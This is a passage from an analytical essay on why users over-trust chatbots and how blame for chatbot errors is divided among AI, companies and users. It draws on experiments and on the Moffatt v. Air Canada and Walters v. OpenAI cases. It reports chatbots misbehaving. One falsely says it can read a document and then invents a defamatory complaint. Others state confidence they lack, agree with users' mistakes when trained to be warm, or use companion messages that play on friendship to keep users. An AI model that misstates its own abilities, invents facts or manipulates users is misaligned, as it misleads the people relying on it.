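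The models' choice of words is partly to blame. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models rarely used hedging words such as "possibly". In one study from 2023, they stated an average confidence of 94 per cent regardless of the quality of their explanations. In another, they were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people may need them most. Even when models do hedge, their hedges don't reliably reflect their internal confidence.

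Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how a confident tone affects readers. Each of 800 participants saw a picture with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers planted errors in much of the reasoning and varied the tone, using words such as "perhaps" in the hedged version, "likely" in the neutral one and "without doubt" in the confident one. Compared with the neutral tone, the confident tone cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39 per cent. It did not significantly change how far readers agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system.

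A company that only asked its users whether they trusted its chatbot would miss this effect. The participants were not very trusting even when the reasoning contained no planted errors, rating their trust at 3.2 out of 7 on average.

Hedging is most useful when it appears on the answers that are wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A user who has time to check only 20 answers and picks them at random will find about two mistakes, and correcting them brings the total to about 92. If the chatbot hedges on 20 answers, including eight of its ten mistakes, and the user checks those instead, the total rises to 98. If it hedges on all 100, the user has to pick at random again.

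Evidence is mixed on whether warnings of doubt help people in practice. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which several measures against over-reliance reduced it but did not make people's reliance more appropriate. They also cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues of an older kind of AI. Displaying a confidence score helped users adjust their trust, but their decisions became no more accurate, because the score could not show which answers at the same level of confidence were wrong.

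### Showing the reasoning

Many chatbots work through a problem in text before they answer, and show users that text or a summary of it. Writing this text, called a chain of thought, lets the model take intermediate steps and tends to make the final answer more accurate. Lack and colleagues accept this but argue that companies should not offer the text to users as an explanation.

Lack and colleagues note that a model's displayed reasoning resembles human deliberation, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption". Readers who already credit AI with superior knowledge may take this resemblance as a further reason to defer. But the text may not describe how the model reached its answer, and what users see may be a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". The researchers worry that readers then see the usual signs of expert judgement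 without knowing whether the judgement is sound.

They also warn of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Someone who watches a model reason well about one task may assume it is competent at others. A system that detects pneumonia on chest scans, for instance, may do badly with rarer diseases.

Lack and colleagues would not be satisfied even if the text accurately recorded how the model reached its answer, because the answer could be wrong and the text could still persuade the reader. They compare AI to medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing precisely how they work, because good trials have shown that patients benefit. On this view, a doctor deciding whether to use an AI system should ask how it performed in trials.

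Lack and colleagues did not test this, and they say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Palod and colleagues tested it by asking 125 high-school graduates to judge whether AI answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the answers alone or with one of four kinds of explanation.

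| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and a case for it, written afterwards | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

People who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so these figures don't support the abstract's description of reasoning traces as "persuasive but not informative". That description fits the one-sided case better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but with only 25 people in each group, a gap that large from the answer-only group would occur by chance about three times in ten.

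Half of the answers in this test were wrong, far more than people would put up with from an everyday chatbot. If the acceptance rates in the table held for a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, users would judge about 72 per cent of its answers correctly when shown the full reasoning, 66 per cent when shown arguments on both sides and 59 per cent when shown the answer alone. A developer might still choose the two-sided version for medical questions, where accepting a wrong answer can do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

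Some of the results do support Lack and colleagues. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, and 44 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong. They also found the one-sided case more helpful than the full reasoning for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that case afterwards. Their sense of understanding evidently depended little on the actual process.

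*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. But they relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or the explanation was inconsistent.

Readers can catch inconsistencies in a model's reasoning, which is a good reason to show it to them. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 69 per cent of readers reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66 per cent when it included invented details, compared with about 16 per cent when it contained no planted error. Both kinds of error also made readers agree less with the verdict. Only 39 per cent reported an error when the reasoning skipped an important step, which was the most common flaw in the reasoning that models produced in ordinary use.

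Two small studies also found benefits. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers were about 29 per cent more accurate on a specialised rating task when they could read a model's explanations. *ReTrace* (2025) tested ways of displaying a model's reasoning as diagrams. Some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated checks and signs of hesitation in the reasoning, which is sensible if the hesitation reflects a hard question.

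Hiding the reasoning would make it harder for users who know the subject to catch mistakes. It would also leave courts and regulators less to examine when advice goes wrong, although they could not assume that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is a notice that the output may be wrong or is not professional advice. It can only change what users do if they notice it, understand it and think it applies to their decision. When the same disclaimer appears under every answer, users can't tell from it which answers to check. A chatbot that hedges on all 100 questions it answers has the same weakness.

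Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs of information about finance, health and AI. Some had no disclaimer, while others had one at the end in ordinary type, at the end in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for the bold version and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, and placement made no significant difference. Because participants reported being influenced even when there was no disclaimer, the ratings are weak evidence of how disclaimers affect people. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence. Disclaimers could well have this effect, but the study's claim that they create overconfidence rests on comments like this one.

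The experiment with the always-wrong assistant is more informative about behaviour. Participants who were unsure and got no feedback usually followed the assistant, even though Jones and colleagues had warned them that it might be wrong. Because everyone got the warning, the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the assistant even more without the warning.

A general warning may also tell people only what they already know. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, interviewed and observed 51 daily users of chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A medical student who had asked for investment advice noticed only after a long exchange that the chatbot had invented a figure. He kept using it. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Another chatbot user, a business owner, was repeatedly promised a presentation,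 but the chatbot failed ten hours before she was due to meet investors and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot too, because she felt that it had helped her so much in other parts of her life.

Both knew the chatbot could be wrong, and neither saw that as a reason to use it less. That can be reasonable if the tool is useful overall. But people who say they distrust a chatbot may still act on what it tells them, so a company can't assume that sceptical users are safe.

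The diabetes patients in Chen and colleagues' study said they would follow their doctor if the doctor and the chatbot disagreed, and some used the chatbot to prepare questions for an appointment. Deferring to the doctor protects patients who ask before acting, but not those who change a dose on the chatbot's advice between appointments, and the seven physicians in the study found the chatbots weak on medication.

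### What developers can change, and what it costs

Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *All Too Human?* that designers add some human cues on purpose, including a name, a voice or a typing icon. Other cues come from training on text that people wrote, and are harder to remove. In an audit of six chatbots, Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, criticised the way answers appear gradually on the screen, as if someone were typing. But chatbots do generate text piece by piece, and showing it as it arrives saves users from waiting for the whole answer. Dropping the name and emoji would be easy, but the cross-country experiment gives little reason to expect that it would reduce trust on average.

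Reducing warmth would probably improve accuracy more, but users would like the product less. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76 per cent of participants said they would prefer a chatbot even more humanlike than the one they had just used. A developer that wants to keep a friendly tone could instead train the model to correct mistakes kindly and test whether it does.

Developers can also train models to hedge when they are unsure. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which brought models' hedging closer to their internal confidence. The drawback of hedging depends on how well the hedges are placed, because unnecessary ones lead users to check or reject correct answers.

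Sources help people find errors only if people read the sources. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can increase trust even when they give the answer little support. The paper also discusses cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. This can reduce over-reliance, but it takes effort, and someone who wants a quick answer may switch to a chatbot that doesn't ask.

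These findings matter because legal responsibility often depends on what harm a company could reasonably have foreseen and what it would have taken to prevent it. The cross-country experiment suggests that a developer could not simply have predicted that a human name would make people trust its chatbot too much. The errors that come with warmth are easier to foresee. Since the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues appeared in July 2025, any developer that trains a chatbot to be warm has had reason to check whether it now agrees with more of its users' mistakes. The developer can do this without human participants, using a set of questions with known answers and a second copy of each question in which the user also mentions feeling sad and suggests a wrong answer.

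## Whom people blame when a humanlike assistant errs

A chatbot's human manner may affect whom people blame for a wrong answer, as well as whether they believe it. Customers who think an assistant has its own judgement could blame the assistant and give less thought to the company that built it. Mello and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in two studies, reported in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*.

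In one study, 309 people talked to a chatbot that used either more or less humanlike language. People trusted the more humanlike version more on every measure of what they said and did. How well the chatbot seemed to respond to their feelings statistically explained the whole effect on their behavior. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no such effect on trust overall in their cross-country experiment, perhaps partly because participants made small talk about food, which gives a chatbot few feelings to respond to.

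In the other study, 430 people read six descriptions of an AI home assistant that did a range of good and bad things. The assistant had many human qualities, few or none. Participants then rated how responsible several parties were, including the assistant and the company that made it. They blamed the assistant more when it had human qualities. Participants who held the AI more responsible also held the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68. A correlation of that size means that ratings of the AI would account for about 46 per cent of the variation in ratings of the company.

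### What the correlation can show

Mello and colleagues conclude that an assistant's human qualities deflect accountability from developers. The researchers chose how humanlike each assistant was, so the descriptions probably caused the extra blame for the AI. But they didn't choose how much each participant blamed the AI, so the correlation between blaming the AI more and blaming the company less doesn't show that one caused the other. Some participants may have blamed the AI and therefore blamed the company less. Others may have first decided that the company had done nothing wrong, then looked for another culprit. A third factor, such as a vague idea of how much companies control their products, could have produced both ratings. To show that a humanlike design protects a company, researchers would need to compare the assistants rather than the participants, and find that average blame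 for the company falls as the assistant becomes more humanlike.

The way participants gave their ratings matters too. If they had to divide a fixed total among the parties, every point for the AI had to come from someone else, which produces a negative correlation by arithmetic alone. When people divide a total among k parties at random, favouring none, the correlation between any two shares is

−1 / (k − 1)

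That is −0.5 for three parties and −0.33 for four. A correlation of −0.68 would still be stronger than either, but less striking than it looks. This problem would not arise if participants rated each party on a separate scale.

In the first study in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo asked 180 people to read about failures based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much mind people saw in the AI, they gave it 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

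Joo then varied how the AI was described. In one experiment, some participants read that an AI that had distributed vaccines unfairly was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. This time participants rated the blame for each party on a separate seven-point scale. The AI's rating rose by about two-thirds of a point, but the company's did not fall significantly. In a final experiment, 101 people again divided 100 per cent of the blame, and the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. The company's share fell, but the evidence is weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which check for a change only in the predicted direction, and by the more usual two-tailed standard neither the AI's gain nor the company's loss would be significant. The company still got more blame than the AI.

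These results suggest that people can blame a humanlike AI more without thinking any better of the company behind it. Blame isn't a fixed quantity, so two drivers who race each other through a town can both be fully to blame for a crash. But an injured person receives a limited sum in compensation, and its cost has to be divided among those responsible. Ratings that must add up to 100 are therefore a poor model of moral blame but quite a good model of how a jury divides damages.

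The wording of news reports and company statements might also shift blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other it had "generated" a recommendation. On a scale of 1 to 100, students rated the company's responsibility at 71 on average, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 42.

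The paper concludes that describing AI as an agent makes people hold companies less responsible. That conclusion depends on a statistical model that adjusts for students' experience with AI, and the unadjusted averages don't support it. Students rated the company's responsibility at 72 on average when the AI was described as an agent and 69 when it was described as a tool. Experience with AI made a clearer difference. The quarter of students with the least experience rated the AI's responsibility at 60 on average, compared with 34 for the quarter with the most.

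### When blame moves to the people nearby

Several experiments have tested how people assign blame between an AI and the person using it, and the results conflict. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. But Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that working with an AI increased the blame on the human. In four studies with about 1,800 people, a two-member team at a bank handled loans badly, for example by discriminating against applicants. Participants held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other team member was an AI than when it was another person. This held even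 when they had to imagine being that employee.

This may be because the AI that hacked bank accounts had picked its own method, while nothing in the loan stories indicated which team member had made the mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held the human more responsible because they thought the AI had less freedom to act. How much of a mind they saw in the AI did not explain the effect. If that is right, a company that advertises a chatbot as an independent agent may shift more blame to it than one that gives it a human name. Speech may not matter much either. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people thought even basic AI assistants shared responsibility with their users, and the result was the same whether they gave advice in words or by touch.

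The assistant's rank may also matter. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with a robot called Nao. When the team failed, people took more of the responsibility themselves if Nao was their subordinate or equal, and assigned more of it to Nao if it was their supervisor. A chatbot that talks like an expert is perhaps closer to a supervisor.

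Courts can't assign fault to an AI, because it isn't a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the fault they would otherwise give the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four stories that included a harmful weight-loss plan and a loss of business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

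About 36 per cent of the jurors had given the AI some fault in at least one case. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were barely more likely to blame it, with correlations of about 0.1. Three jurors gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript but reassigned the AI's share quite differently:

| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
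| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C cut the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. In much of the United States, courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so on a loss of $100,000 the victim would recover $90,000 under juror A's division and $75,000 under juror C's.

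In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. That figure falls to 27 per cent after allowing for proportional scaling, as with juror B. Some of the remaining movement may come from people changing their minds on a second look, but the results suggest that blame placed on a machine doesn't automatically return to the company that deployed it.

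### The responsibility gap

How people assign blame doesn't settle who deserves it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with machines that learn, sometimes nobody does. Applied to a chatbot, the argument goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. With an ordinary program, a harmful result can be traced to instructions that somebody wrote and could have checked.
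3. A learning machine gets its behaviour from training. Its makers can't predict each output, and often can't explain it afterwards.
4. The makers may therefore lack both control and foresight over the particular output that did the harm.
5. If the user couldn't foresee the harm either, and the machine isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame, no one is left.

The invented canyon in Peru fits this description. Nobody at the chatbot's developer wrote the words "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" or had any reason to expect them. Bertina and Shakeri point out that the training data and the model are so large that it is practically impossible to say exactly why a chatbot produced one string of words rather than another.

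The argument is strongest when applied to a single sentence, but a developer makes its important decisions well before the chatbot produces that sentence. Someone who lets a dog that bites run loose in a park is to blame when it bites someone, even if they couldn't know whom it would bite. Suppose a chatbot gives a million travel answers a day and 1 per cent are wrong. Its developer can expect about 10,000 wrong answers a day but can't predict which ones. The developer either chose to release the chatbot with that error rate or didn't bother to measure it. Either way, it controlled the release and could foresee the general kind of harm.

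Developers aren't always to blame for releasing a chatbot they know will make some errors. Doctors prescribe drugs knowing that a few patients will have bad reactions, and they do nothing wrong if the benefits justify the risk and they take proper care. A developer that tested its chatbot well, fixed what it could and warned users about the rest might likewise deserve no blame for an error that slipped through. The harm would then be no one's fault, as in many ordinary accidents, though the question of who should pay for it would remain.

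One answer is that whoever profits from a product should also bear its costs. Nguyen and colleagues set out two legal versions of this idea without endorsing either. If the AI is like an employee, its share of fault passes to the employer, even if the employer wasn't careless. If it is like a product, the company can insure against the harm and spread the cost among its customers, as Justice Traynor of California argued about manufacturers in 1944. Profit is a better reason for making a company compensate people than for blaming it, since making money from something isn't in itself a fault. The argument is also weaker against people who release a model for free and earn nothing from it. And customers, including those who can least afford other advice, would pay for the insurance through higher prices.

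The opposite problem is also common. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Kiener's (2025) idea of "responsibility abundance", in which so many parties might be responsible that it is hard to settle on any of them. In their example, a bank's loan officer followed the procedure, the software vendor maintains that its model only made recommendations, and the compliance team can't find one decisive act. Each of them may have done something wrong, but it is hard to get any of them to answer for it. Bovens's questions about who can demand an explanation, and from whom, are more useful here than a theory of blame.

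### Novels, games and chatbots

A company's control over a chatbot doesn't end with its release. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, build their case for holding AI companies morally responsible mainly on this point. They are concerned with companion chatbots, and begin with a Belgian man and an American teenager who killed themselves after long involvement with a chatbot character. (The Belgian's chatbot was also called Eliza.)

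One account of attachment to chatbots borrows an idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. Children playing doctor can use a cup as a stethoscope, and readers use a novel's text in a similar way to guide what they imagine. Readers know that the characters don't exist but are moved by them anyway. On this view, people who become attached to a chatbot need not be deluded, because they may be playing a similar game. Unlike a novel, the chatbot responds to them, so the person and the chatbot create the story together.

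Voinea and colleagues then ask what the makers of different kinds of fiction can control and foresee.

| | Novel | Online video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the content | The author | The developer, with some choices left to players | The company and the user together |
| What the maker can change after release | Only later editions | Rules and features | The model's behaviour, its safeguards and its persona |
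| What the maker can observe | Very little | Players' behaviour, mostly in aggregate | Individual conversations |

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of young men killing themselves as its hero does. Goethe could not watch his readers or change the copies they had bought, so Voinea and colleagues would ask a novelist only to take basic care in writing and perhaps include a warning. Game developers can do more. Riot Games, for example, tracks abusive behaviour among *League of Legends* players and intervenes automatically. An AI company has less control over the content than a game developer because each user steers the conversation, but it can detect harmful patterns across many conversations and change the chatbot. When the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, noticed that its characters were sexually harassing users, it updated them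 to reduce erotic role play.

Voinea and colleagues hold people morally responsible for a harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to reduce. AI companies are often responsible by this test, even though they can't predict individual replies. The researchers add that companies deliberately blur the line between fiction and reality. When a chatbot tells a user "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday", the company is using the habits of human friendship to bring the user back, and the message appears in a window that looks just like a text-message conversation. The researchers think a company may have to withdraw its product if grave harms recur despite serious efforts to prevent them.

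The comparison with fiction suits companion chatbots better than chatbots that give advice. The tourists in Peru took the description as fact, not make-believe, and paid to go there. But the argument about control and foresight doesn't depend on this comparison, so it also applies to a chatbot that gives travel or medical advice.

Monitoring is less helpful for catching wrong advice, though. A program can usually find a conversation about suicide by searching for certain words, but it can't tell an invented canyon from a real one without checking a map. Testing chatbots on questions with known answers catches such errors better and also protects users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would object to a company examining what they wrote.

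A company can't escape responsibility by choosing not to look, because the test is what a prudent company could have foreseen, and wilful ignorance isn't prudent. But a developer that lets people download a model and run it on their own computers is, like Goethe, unable to watch or correct their copies, so its responsibility has to depend more on the decision to release the model.

### What users can fairly be blamed for

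Users also have some control, since nobody has to follow a chatbot's advice. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), many people who judged stories about an AI behaving badly criticised the human in the story. "You can always just walk away," one said. Another said they would have switched to a different model. Others blamed the programmer. The students who read about Dr. A.I. held the patients who took its cure almost as responsible as the AI.

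There is a good case for holding users responsible. Adults generally know that chatbots make mistakes, and treating them as unable to weigh advice would be condescending. They choose what to ask and may leave out a fact that would have changed the answer. Someone who wants a particular reply can keep rephrasing the question until they get it. If companies were held responsible for every foolish use of a correct answer, they might refuse to discuss health or money at all, and careful users would lose something valuable.

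The argument about a foreseeable rate of error also applies to users, who should expect a few of the answers they get to be wrong. But they can't bring the rate down, as the developer can. Whether they ought to check an answer depends roughly on whether

e × L > c

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of checking, assuming that a check would catch the error. With a 1 per cent chance of error and $160 at stake, the expected loss is only $1.60, and few people would spend an hour to avoid that. The tourists had more than money at risk on a remote mountain route, and a phone call to a local guide would have cost little. It seems fair to put some of the blame on them, if they had reason to think that the chatbot might have invented the place.

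A parent who asks at midnight how much medicine to give a feverish child is in a different position. A wrong dose could do serious harm, so the parent ought to look for a pharmacist or a reliable leaflet. If neither is available, following an adviser that is right 99 times in 100 may be the best choice, and a parent who then gets a wrong answer has been unlucky but not careless. Telling this parent to "verify important information" assumes they already have the knowledge they were looking for. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the parent's earlier conversations with the chatbot may not have given any warning either.

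Children, and adults in a mental health crisis, may be less able to judge an answer even when it is easy to check. Professionals who pass on a chatbot's wrong answer are often blamed because they are usually better able to check it than anyone else involved, and the people they serve rely on them to do so.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025) that moralising about people's use of AI draws attention away from companies and governments. They compare it with criticism of the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles. Such moralising can have this effect in public debate, where attention is limited. But a user's carelessness doesn't lessen a developer's, and a fair judgement can find fault with both.

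### Whether companies gain from a humanlike design

Mello and colleagues call the incentives perverse because a company could gain users' trust through a humanlike design and escape some of the blame when that trust proves misplaced. This would pay only if the company's own share of the blame fell and that saved it money through fewer lawsuits, fewer lost customers or fewer new regulations. Joo's results leave it uncertain whether the company's share would fall. Whether a smaller share would save money depends partly on the courts, where a company can argue, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

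Evidence also suggests that a humanlike design can hurt a company when things go wrong. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) reports five studies, one of which covered nearly 35,000 chats between a mobile phone company's chatbot and its customers. When customers were angry, a humanlike appearance made them less satisfied. It could also lower their opinion of the company and make them less willing to buy from it again. The researchers attribute this to people expecting more help from a humanlike chatbot than it can give. The studies looked at customer service before the current generation of chatbots, and the customers already had a complaint against the company, so someone who gets bad medical advice from a trusted companion may react differently.

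Companies have other reasons to make chatbots humanlike, because users prefer them that way and send them more messages. If the design also deflects blame, that is an extra benefit for the company. This benefit could influence design without anyone intending it, because a company that receives fewer complaints about a friendly chatbot has less reason to look for its mistakes.

Treating the AI's fault as the company's would remove much of that benefit. Under the employer rule that Nguyen and colleagues describe, if a jury put 40 per cent of the fault on the company and 15 per cent on its chatbot, the company would be responsible for 55 per cent. This could be harsh on a careful company if jurors blamed the chatbot only because it had a name and a friendly voice. But the company chose both, and the rule would give it a financial reason to consider how people react to them.

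## Air Canada's chatbot and whose statement it was

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could get the lower fare if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not consider requests made after the trip.

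Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly to Toronto and C$845.38 to fly home. By Moffatt's account, an Air Canada employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned when to apply. When the airline would not pay the difference, Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The employee also said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

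The tourists in Peru probably had too little at stake to go to court. Moffatt's loss was small too, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims. It charged $125 and decided the case from written submissions, and Moffatt had no lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt did not name a legal claim, but Rivers recognised the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. To prove it, a claimant has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

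Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service. The standard of care, meaning the level of caution the law expects, required the airline to take reasonable steps to give customers accurate information. The chatbot's answer was easy to prove false because it contradicted the airline's own page and an employee had already called it misleading.

Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, but gave little explanation. The airline had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was or how anyone had tested it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the case, the lawyer Sookman (2024) regrets that the decision explains so little about why the airline was negligent. Rivers came close to treating the wrong answer as proof of carelessness, which would be hard on a company that tests its chatbot well and misses one mistake. But only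 Air Canada could have told the tribunal what precautions it had taken, and it didn't describe any.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website instead of relying on the chatbot. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt could easily have clicked the link, and several hundred dollars were at stake. But Moffatt had no reason to expect a different rule on the linked page, and Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot's answer once for everybody.

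The loss was the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare for the flights. Air Canada produced no evidence of that fare, so Rivers accepted the figure of $380, added taxes and charges, and arrived at $979.48 for both flights. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and the $125 fee. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an addition error. The damages are roughly what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had been true. The amount also fits if a correct answer would have led Moffatt to request the lower fare before flying.

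### Why the airline could not blame its chatbot

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Rivers took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though commentators often attribute it to the airline.

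The argument fails even if a chatbot is like an employee, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. If the argument held for all of Air Canada's representatives, the airline would not be responsible for anything its staff said at a check-in desk. Moffatt also could not have sued the chatbot instead. Rivers rejected the argument for the simpler reason that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or in a chat.

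Sookman compares the case with an older American case in which an insurer's computer renewed a policy. The court held the company to the renewal because a computer follows its programmers' directions, and concluded, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." That reasoning is open to Matthias's objection that nobody writes the instructions behind a learning machine's particular outputs. The objection doesn't apply to Rivers's reasoning, because a company can be responsible for its website whether or not anyone there foresaw the words on it.

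Lawyers cite the decision far beyond British Columbia. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, start from it to ask whether a South African company is liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. But a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicts that the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court". The decision also leaves open whether a well-drafted contract term could have protected Air Canada, because the airline tried to rely on its terms without giving the tribunal a copy.

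It is also unclear what kind of chatbot Air Canada used. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have been an older kind that picks from replies written in advance. If so, a person wrote the false sentence, which makes it much easier to say whose it was. The tribunal also had no outside developer to consider. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts to place the risk of new AI tools on the companies that use them, at least at first and particularly in disputes with consumers, but think it will be more complicated to assign that risk when one company develops a tool and another uses it.

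### An accusation that its reader did not believe

In May 2025 OpenAI won a case about a more damaging falsehood. Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, had sued the company for defamation, which means harming someone's reputation by telling others something false about them. ChatGPT had given the false information only to Frederick Riehl, a journalist who had been Walters's friend for more than a decade. Riehl also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that had just sued the attorney general of Washington State.

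OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. Riehl pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and entered only the complaint's web address. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. Riehl entered the address again, and ChatGPT apologised and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. He asked once more whether it could read the document, and it said yes and named Walters as the defendant. Riehl then asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT supplied one.

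Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real complaint did not mention him. As with Guinzburg's essays, ChatGPT invented more as it was asked more questions, and it later described the document as a "genuine legal complaint". But Riehl had the real complaint, and he also searched online and phoned the head of the foundation. Within about an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

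Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, first refused to dismiss the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. She later granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no disputed fact could change the result. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating facts about Walters, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no loss, as he admitted under questioning.

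Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. That would be strict liability, or liability without fault, and Georgia defamation law requires at least negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified, unchallenged, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Because Walters was a public figure, American constitutional law also required him to show that OpenAI knew the accusation was false or probably false.

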